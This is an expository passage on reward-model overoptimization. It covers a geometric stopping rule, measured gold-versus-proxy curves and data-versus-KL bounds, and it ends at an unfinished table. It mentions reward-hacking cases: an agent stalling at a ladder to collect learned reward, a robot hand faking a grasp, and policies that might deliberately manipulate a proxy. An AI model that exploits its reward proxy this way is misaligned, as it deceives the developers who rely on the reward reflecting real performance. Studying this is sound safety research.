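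Later turns in the path of steepest ascent are more likely to make the true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy return per unit of distance never increases along this path. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line would lie inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken that direction from the beginning. As the gain per unit of distance shrinks, the path points further away from the proxy's direction, and more of the possible true rewards at a given angle to the proxy would decrease along it.

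A small angle doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the polytope may be nearly flat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* illustrates this with the agent that waits forever at an intermediate goal. Suppose the final goal is worth 20, the intermediate goal is worth −1, and a round trip takes 17 steps on average. Making these trips earns 19/17, or about 1.12, per step. Suppose also that the proxy values the intermediate goal at 1.5 instead of −1. The angle between the two rewards is only 6.3°, and their correlation across the three states is 0.994. But under the proxy, waiting at the intermediate goal earns 1.5 per step, while making trips earns 1.26. The best policy under the proxy therefore waits there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The polytope is nearly flat because no policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the final goal, so turning the reward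 by 5.6° is enough to move the optimum from the best corner to the worst.

### Smoother paths and gradient training

Actual training doesn't follow steepest ascent exactly. The bonus for random action that Karwowski and colleagues used in their experiments keeps every action's probability above zero, so the policy's path curves where steepest ascent would turn sharply. In the three-action example, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{R_1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the bonus. As $\alpha$ decreases, true return peaks at about 0.93 when $\alpha$ is near 3, falls back to 0 when $\alpha$ is about 0.72, and approaches −1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. A KL penalty with a uniform base policy gives the same curve. True return therefore still rises and then falls, but its peak is lower than the 1.33 reached by steepest ascent.

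Language models usually learn through policy gradients, which raise the probability of sampled responses in line with their reward. This can follow quite a different path. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed it for simple policies with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit changes at a rate of

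$$\text{probability of the response} \times (\text{its proxy reward} - \text{current average proxy reward}).$$

The probability of rare responses therefore grows slowly, even if their proxy reward is very high. Suppose the policy in the three-action example starts by taking action 1 once in 1,000 tries and the other two equally often. The logit of action 2 then initially rises about 390 times as fast as that of action 1. The policy shifts toward action 2, which has the highest true reward, and may stay near it for a long time before the slightly higher proxy reward for action 1 has much effect.

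Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect the policy within a fixed training time. The longer the training, the more improbable the responses must be for this to hold. Some errors even help, because training can stall for a long time around a mediocre response that is common at the start. A proxy that wrongly gives that response a low reward can make true reward rise faster. The angle between two rewards doesn't capture these effects because it doesn't depend on where training starts.

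### How often true return fell in simulations

To estimate how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxies in four kinds of small environment:

- In Gridworld, the agent moves around a square grid, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14, until it reaches one of two opposite corners.
- Cliff is a grid whose bottom row is a cliff. A move next to the edge has a 50% chance of ending in a fall.
- RandomMDP has 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and randomly drawn transitions.
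- In TreeMDP, the agent descends a branching tree 2 to 9 levels deep. Half of the end points stop the run, and the rest lead back to the top.

For each environment, they drew two rewards at random, the true reward $R_0$ and a second reward $R_1$. Both usually had positive values for states that end the run and negative values elsewhere, with 10% to 90% of the values set to zero. They mixed the two in different proportions, $(1-t)R_0 + tR_1$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, to make ten proxies ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. They then optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, using either a bonus for random action or a Boltzmann policy.

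The experiment produced 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues measure a drop as the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. On this scale, the drop in the three-action example is 2.33/7, or 0.33. In the experiment, true return dropped in 19.3% of cases. In most of the others, more pressure never reduced it.

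A drop of any size counted, and most were small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the fitted lines imply an average drop of about 1% to 3% of the distance between the worst and best policies, counting runs without a drop as zero. Drops were larger when the angle between the rewards was larger (a correlation of 0.29), and true return peaked later when the angle was smaller, as the geometry suggests. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The number of states had no significant effect, though even the largest environments were tiny compared with a language model's.

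The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers mixed the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often learned rewards fail. A set with fewer close proxies would probably have produced more drops. One reader of the post by Karwowski and colleagues pointed out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes falls the general case in this picture. The same reader called the assumption of uniformly random rewards extremely dubious. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary random differences between two rewards are enough to cause a fall, even without heavy-tailed errors or a clever exploit.

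Learned rewards also have systematic errors. These can be worse than random errors because they may line up closely with the direction in which training pushes the policy after a turn, which random errors are unlikely to do in a space of many dimensions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes one such error. People who compare two short clips of behavior often prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, but the standard learning method assumes that they judge only the reward within the clip. The paper proves that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the value of each state (the future reward that people expect from it) instead of its reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, where it could collect reward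 indefinitely for this sign of progress.

### Stopping before the fall

The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the developer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. Suppose also that the next step of training would move the occupancy measure from $\eta_i$ to $\eta_{i+1}$, at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the step, so the angle between the step and the true reward is $\varphi + \theta$. True return falls if this angle exceeds 90°, which is the same as

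$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

The developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ from the proxy alone, because the step raises proxy return by $\cos\varphi$ times the length of the step times the length of the projected proxy. Substituting this gives the rule that Karwowski and colleagues prove. Stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|MR_1\|.$$

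The rule stops optimization when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below a threshold. Until then, no step can lower the true return for any true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping point also has the highest guaranteed true return of any policy on the path, for true rewards of a fixed length. If the gain does increase somewhere, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents true return from falling.

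In the three-action example, the threshold is 0.771 × 6.16 = 4.76. Proxy return rises by 6.16 per unit of distance on the way to the first boundary, so training continues. Along the boundary it rises by only 0.71 per unit, so training stops when it reaches the boundary, with a true return of 1.33. Stopping there avoids a fall to −1 if the true reward is the original one, but misses a rise to 4.16 if it is the mirrored one. Any policy that does better than 1.33 under one of these rewards does worse under the other.

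Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same simulated environments. It prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of true reward on average:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |
| TreeMDP | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworld | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover both ways of applying pressure. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small. In some runs the loss was negative, meaning that the policy did better by stopping, but on average the rule gave up more true reward than it saved. Judging by a line fitted to the runs in which full optimization caused a drop, stopping helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best policies. The line fits loosely, so this figure is rough. The rule makes sense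 mainly when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain, and Karwowski and colleagues also recommend it for that use.

A commenter on the Karwowski and colleagues post suspected that the early-stopping rule would usually stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit. If the true reward might favor falling into pits, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump. Another commenter replied that a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can rule out true rewards this opposed to the proxy. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how tight a limit the developer can justify.

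### The bound on the angle

If the assumed bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. In the three-action example, any bound between 6.6° and 90° stops training at the right place. With a bound of 6°, the threshold is 0.64, so training continues along the boundary to a true return of −1, just as it would without the rule.

A validation test on ordinary behavior can easily give a bound that is too small. For example, the earlier base policy chooses action 1 once in 1,000 times and the other two equally often. Both rewards put action 2 exactly 7 points above action 3, and the base policy rarely chooses action 1, so the correlation between the two rewards over its behavior is 0.9985. Someone who treated this correlation as the cosine of the angle would get 3.1° instead of 50.5°, and the rule would never stop training.

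John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments on the Karwowski and colleagues post. He argued that a proxy that is approximately right everywhere leads to a nearly optimal result, but that in the standard real-world cases of Goodhart's law, the proxy isn't even approximately right once behavior moves outside the familiar range. He therefore saw the problem as one of generalization rather than approximation. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can look close on a particular policy's behavior while the angle between them is large. The angle weights every state and action equally, including those that people never see.

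The theorem still holds despite this objection, but it is harder to use. A valid bound on the angle requires knowing how the proxy generalizes, which the developer is usually unsure about. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It limits how far a proxy can overestimate a policy by assuming that the error stays below some function of the policy's distance from the base policy, but it leaves estimating that function for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

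Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or directly from expensive expert judgments. Even with the true reward available, sampling can give poor estimates. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues estimated a closely related distance in a simulated robot-arm reaching task. They compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping, so the real distance was 0. The estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to an angle of about 53°, probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always makes the distance look larger. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the right order, but a stopping rule depends on the size of the angle, and an estimate this high would stop training far too early.

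Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation in large environments. For a language model, the list would need an entry for every possible response to every prompt.

The rule may be more useful for deciding when to collect more data than for deciding when to stop for good. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the inequality holds, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller bound, and then resumes training. They prove that it ends at the best policy under the true reward if the bounds are always valid and shrink to zero. In the three-action example, training would pause at the first boundary, where the only open question is whether action 1 or action 2 is better. If people say action 2 is better, the developer can reject the mirrored reward, correct the proxy and continue training until the true return reaches 4.

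## What did the first measured overoptimization curves show?

Geometry explains why true reward can peak, but finding the peak for a real reward model requires measurement. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because each point on the curve averages many judgments and nearby points differ only slightly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human judges.

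### A reward model as the judge

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. A base policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers marked whichever response had the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and held out the other 10,000 for testing. They excluded two smaller proxies because they did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

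They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its gold reward. They used best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

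Measuring best-of-$n$ would take many more samples if every value of $n$ needed fresh draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier that year, describes how to estimate the curve for every $n$ up to $N$ from one set of $N$ responses. The method ranks the responses by proxy reward, then averages the gold reward of the highest-ranked response over every subset of size $n$. The response $i$-th from the bottom is the highest-ranked in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, so its gold reward gets that share of the weight. With four responses and $n$ = 2, there are six pairs. The top response is highest in three, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none.

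Results for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| $n$ | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
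| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer ranks first at $n$ = 10 but no longer does by $n$ = 30. Smooth curves appeared only after the researchers averaged over many prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{KL}$. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. With $R$ for the average gold reward, they found

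$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The score there is $R = \alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and so four times its KL.

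For reinforcement learning, the slope of $R$ is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so $R$ peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. It falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the distance at the peak and $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL.

If $x$ is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, the formulas reduce to $x(2-x)$ and $x(1 - \log x)$ times the peak gain. Every curve of each kind therefore has the same shape:

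| KL relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-$n$ | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

A developer who stops optimizing within a factor of two of the KL at which true reward peaks loses at most 17% of the gain with best-of-$n$ and 8% with reinforcement learning. Stopping at half that KL loses less of the gain than stopping at twice it.

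In practice, best-of-$n$ can hardly reach the bottom rows of the table. With made-up values of $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.15, gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws, and the gain disappears at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that lasted about 2.7 times as long in total as it took to reach the peak would lose everything it gained.

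The reinforcement-learning peak is also harder to predict, because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves it to 35 nats, whereas the same change moves a best-of-$n$ peak by only 23%.

Proxy and gold reward start to diverge long before gold reward falls. If proxy reward rises in proportion to $d$, the best-of-$n$ formula implies that each extra point of proxy reward adds less gold reward than the last. When KL reaches a quarter of its value at the gold reward peak, an extra point adds half as much gold reward as it did at the start, and at the peak it adds none. The curves plot average rewards, so they don't show how well the two rewards correlate among the optimized responses.

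### Testing the formulas

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

This prediction was made in advance, but it extrapolated less far than the number of draws suggests, since $d$ increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Over a short enough range, any smooth curve that starts at zero looks like $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, because these are the first two terms of its Taylor series. The result is therefore better evidence that nothing abrupt happened between 6 and 10 nats than that this exact formula is right. An abrupt change was possible, for example if one response in 10,000 had exploited the proxy and scored terribly under the gold model.

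The test of the reinforcement-learning formula was weaker because Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing all the data. They then fitted its constants to the lower part of each curve and checked it against the rest. They had also tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, but that version extrapolated much worse. They tried a power law too, $d(\alpha - \beta d^\gamma)$, whose best fits had a small $\gamma$, which makes them nearly the same as the logarithmic formula but with an extra constant.

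The logarithmic formula almost certainly fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. It also implies, oddly, that a larger $\beta$ would increase gold reward below 1 nat, where $\log d$ is negative.

Proxy reward was harder to model than gold reward. It rose roughly in proportion to $d$, but curved enough that a straight line fit the best-of-$n$ results poorly. The fits also underestimated proxy reward at high KL.

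### What moved the peak

**Proxy size.** With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies overoptimized less. For both methods, $\beta$ fell by roughly the same amount each time the proxy grew by a given factor. This trend can't continue forever, because $\beta$ would eventually become negative. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, so only $\beta$ varied. Because $\log 1 = 0$, all the fitted curves give the same gold reward at 1 nat. Beyond that point, larger proxies have higher curves.

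Training proxies on more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and going through the same comparisons four times lowered it to 0.684 without changing gold reward. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave much better gold reward, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than extra training steps. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to do clearly better than chance. Other experiments at OpenAI had suggested the opposite, so this result may be specific to the setup.

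The constants varied less regularly with data than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the relationship with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

The policy with 6 billion parameters started with higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations, and so a better starting point for the same kind of update. They compared only two sizes, so the results are weak evidence about much larger policies.

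In experiments with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, a KL penalty made training settle at a lower KL. But at any given KL, gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked no better than stopping early.

The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL but did not raise gold reward. Theory predicts the proxy gain, because the exact solution to the penalized objective has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL. In a discussion of Gao and colleagues' post about the paper, one reader was shocked that training with and without the penalty produced different policies with the same gold score. The reader added that this couldn't happen with a nearly perfect proxy, because extra proxy reward would then bring extra gold reward. One of the researchers guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL, and that those steps "do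 something weird".

Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in their others, because it seemed sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

### Do the two constants measure different failures?

Gao and colleagues interpreted the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and $\alpha$ as a regressional Goodhart effect, and $\beta$ as mostly an extremal Goodhart effect.

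The theory of selection for noise supports the first interpretation. With normally distributed scores, the average best of $n$ draws rises almost linearly in $d$, staying between 1.28$d$ and 1.35$d$ standard deviations above the mean for every $n$ from 2 to 60,000. If the proxy's only flaw is independent normal noise, and its correlation with gold reward is $\rho$, gold reward still rises almost linearly, with the slope multiplied by $\rho$. When the tails are light, Mroueh's bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,KL}$ likewise limits any method to at most a linear rise in $d$.

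Such noise can't explain $\beta$, because it can't make gold reward fall. Failures on unfamiliar responses are a natural candidate, and they would plausibly become milder as proxies get larger, which fits the decrease in $\beta$.

But the fit doesn't establish either interpretation, because the initial slope depends on how well the rewards correlate over the base policy's responses, whatever keeps the correlation below 1. For example, if a proxy adds a bonus for length, and length varies independently of quality, the bonus acts exactly like noise under best-of-$n$. The remedies differ, however, because averaging several labels reduces random error but not consistent bias. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels contained no random error, since the response with the higher gold reward always won, so any "noise" came from what the proxies had failed to learn.

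The difference between the slopes also depends on the scale of the proxy reward. If each point of proxy reward brings 0.64 points of gold reward, multiplying the proxy by 0.64 makes the slopes equal without making the proxy any less noisy. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. This tends to shrink the scores of inaccurate proxies and so hides some of the gap that noise creates.

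In the reinforcement-learning formula, even the division between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies $d$ by a factor $c$ of about 1.2. The same curve then has a new $\alpha$ equal to $(\alpha + \beta \log c)/c$, which mixes the two old constants. Two proxies with the same $\alpha$ in nats but different values of $\beta$ would therefore have different values of $\alpha$ in bits, although the amount of noise in a proxy can't depend on the unit.

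Mechanisms other than extremal Goodhart can produce the fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a fall from independent errors with heavy tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with heavy-tailed errors that doesn't assume independence. In the geometric account of Karwowski and colleagues, true reward can fall because no available change to the policy improves both rewards at once.

Mroueh derives an upper bound on gold reward with the same two parts as the best-of-$n$ formula, a term in $\sqrt{KL}$ minus a term in KL. The derivation assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL. This assumption produces the second term, so the bound isn't independent support for the extremal interpretation. The bound applies to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, whereas the measured reinforcement-learning curves followed the logarithmic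 formula.

The logarithmic formula also fits some cases where the interpretation of $\alpha$ does not apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describes methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. These methods have no separate proxy reward model, so there is no proxy slope to compare with $\alpha$.

Another reader objected in the post's discussion that Goodhart effects have no reason to separate so neatly. One of the researchers replied that noise satisfying the assumptions of their proof can be separated out, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The 2023 conference version of Gao and colleagues' paper keeps the interpretation of $\alpha$ but omits that of $\beta$. Settling the question would require evidence about individual responses, such as whether the proxy's worst errors beyond the peak involve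 kinds of response missing from its training data.

### What a gold model leaves out

These curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not from what people want. The gold model gave the pothole answer a slightly higher reward than the sponge. Human labels also contain errors. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues' setup doesn't capture the mismatch between labels and human intent, which they wrote may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

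The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they probably shared some mistakes. When both overrate the same bad response, the experiment records no error. The conference version therefore describes the measured overoptimization as a lower bound, and says the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Some of the apparent benefit of larger proxies could come from their being more similar to the gold model.

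The KL values for best-of-$n$ came from the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed is only an upper bound. If the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the real KL levels off at 9.2 nats, while the formula gives 10.0 at $n$ = 60,000 and keeps rising. Correcting this would shift points horizontally but not change the gold reward measured at each $n$.

All the main experiments used one set of prompts, one family of models and mostly default PPO settings, though the researchers saw visually similar curves for a model that answers questions by browsing the web. They also warned that the trends could break down, perhaps abruptly, for policies able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. If a policy began to do this only beyond some level of ability or optimization pressure, its gold reward could follow the fitted curve closely until then, so a good fit would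 not rule out a later breakdown.

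## How much optimization can a given amount of preference data support?

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for how the benefit of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the base policy, the highest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

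The gain grows slowly with both KL and the amount of data. With plenty of data, doubling the gain takes four times the KL. If data is the limit instead, doubling the gain means going from $M$ comparisons to $M^4$, for example from 600 to about 130 billion.

### A model with independent rewards

The formula comes from a simplified model, similar to the one Marklund and colleagues used to study how much information a safe proxy needs. The model has a fixed set of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, and a policy must answer with a relevant one.

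The developer collects $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, choosing the pairs without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. In the simplest version, the response with the higher reward always wins. The base policy is independent of the rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The developer may use the comparisons in any way to optimize the policy, with or without a reward model, so the limits below apply however the developer trains the proxy.

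### Two limits on the gain

The limit from the KL budget uses a standard inequality. For any quantity $f$, the average under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base policy. Let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so $R$ is normal under it and the logarithm equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

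$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh's ceiling on the proxy score has the same form, but this bound applies to true reward.

The limit from the data starts with a count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt on average. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best response that is both compared and relevant exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The gain can't be larger than the average of $Z$. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over these responses,

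$$E[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $e^{tE[Z]}$ is at most $E[e^{tZ}]$. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ as before gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Every policy must satisfy both limits, so the smaller one binds. A KL budget of $K$ nats lets a policy pick roughly the best of $e^K$ responses, while the data are enough to identify at most the best of about $2pM$. Allowing more KL or collecting more comparisons therefore helps only if it raises the smaller limit.

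The value of more data depends heavily on $p$. The limit from the data, in units of $\sigma$, is:

| Comparisons | $p$ = 1 | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 30,000,000 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Having 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37% if every response is relevant to every prompt, but sixfold if one response in 10,000 is relevant.

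The square root comes from earlier work on misleading statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) studied analysts who look at many estimates and report the most striking one. If the estimates have roughly normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reported one overstates the truth by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$ on average, where $I$ measures in nats how much the choice depends on the errors. If all $m$ estimates are pure noise, picking the highest gives $I = \log m$. A scientist who tests 2,000 genes and reports the strongest correlation may therefore overstate it by up to 3.9 standard errors on average. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the policy selects among rewards instead of errors, so the same mathematics limits a real gain.

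Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes near the limits. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once, which uses all $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets, the gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. When $p = 1$, this is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The gap widens as $p$ shrinks, and the guarantee no longer holds once fewer than about four of the ranked responses are relevant on average.

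### Why the theorem doesn't predict a decline

The upper limit levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, but it never decreases. The true reward in the construction doesn't decrease either, because Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its posterior mean, which is its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy based on the comparisons, expected proxy return then equals expected true return.

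Suppose that $\mu = 0$ and the data contain a single comparison. The winner's posterior mean is $0.56\sigma$, the loser's is $-0.56\sigma$, and every other response's is 0. A policy that always picks the winner has a proxy return of $0.56\sigma$ and, on average, the same true return. The winner may be poor in a particular case, but averaged over all the rewards the responses might have had, each extra point of proxy return brings one extra point of true return.

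Decision analysts have long used this kind of correction. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, and that adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods avoids this. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't make this adjustment. On a single comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so the loss doesn't stop the lead at $1.13\sigma$. A trained network also gives a wide range of scores to responses unlike any in its training data, whereas the posterior mean of such a response in the model is $\mu$.

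Aouad and colleagues warn that letting $K$ grow faster than $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimization. This may be true of real reward models, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, because a decline in true reward also requires that average true reward fall somewhere as the proxy score rises. If that never happens for a given prompt, neither best-of-$n$ sampling nor a weaker KL penalty can reduce expected true reward, however noisy the proxy is.

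Errors on unfamiliar responses can easily make true reward fall as optimization increases. Suppose that true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy equals it on 99% of the base policy's responses. The other 1% are unlike the training data, and their proxy scores have a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to their true reward. Best-of-100 sampling still raises true reward by about 2.3, compared with 2.5 for a perfect proxy. The gain falls to 1.9 for best-of-1,000 and to only about 0.35 for best-of-10,000, because by then the selected response is usually an unfamiliar one. If the proxy were the posterior mean of true reward, it would score every unfamiliar response 0, and the gain would keep rising.

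A large decline in true reward also requires a large error in the proxy. Mroueh shows that if the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response, the true gain from best-of-$n$ differs from the proxy gain by at most $2\varepsilon$. Since the proxy gain never falls as $n$ grows, the true reward can't fall more than $2\varepsilon$ below its peak.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward under the same KL penalty. The proxy's error enters the formula as exp(error / penalty weight). They conclude that the harm grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and that this explains the declines Gao and colleagues measured. But a weak penalty does harm only when the errors favor worse responses. In the favorable case that Kwa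 and colleagues described, where the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, the formula gives a loss of exactly zero at every penalty weight.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The gold model compared these responses in 300 separate pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to all 300,000.

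They tested each proxy using best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt and $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached. They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks, with ten models per fit. For the smallest proxy, the fit using $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$, 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$.

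They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their proxy score, which approximates the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. The $R^2$ values were similar:

| Proxy size | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
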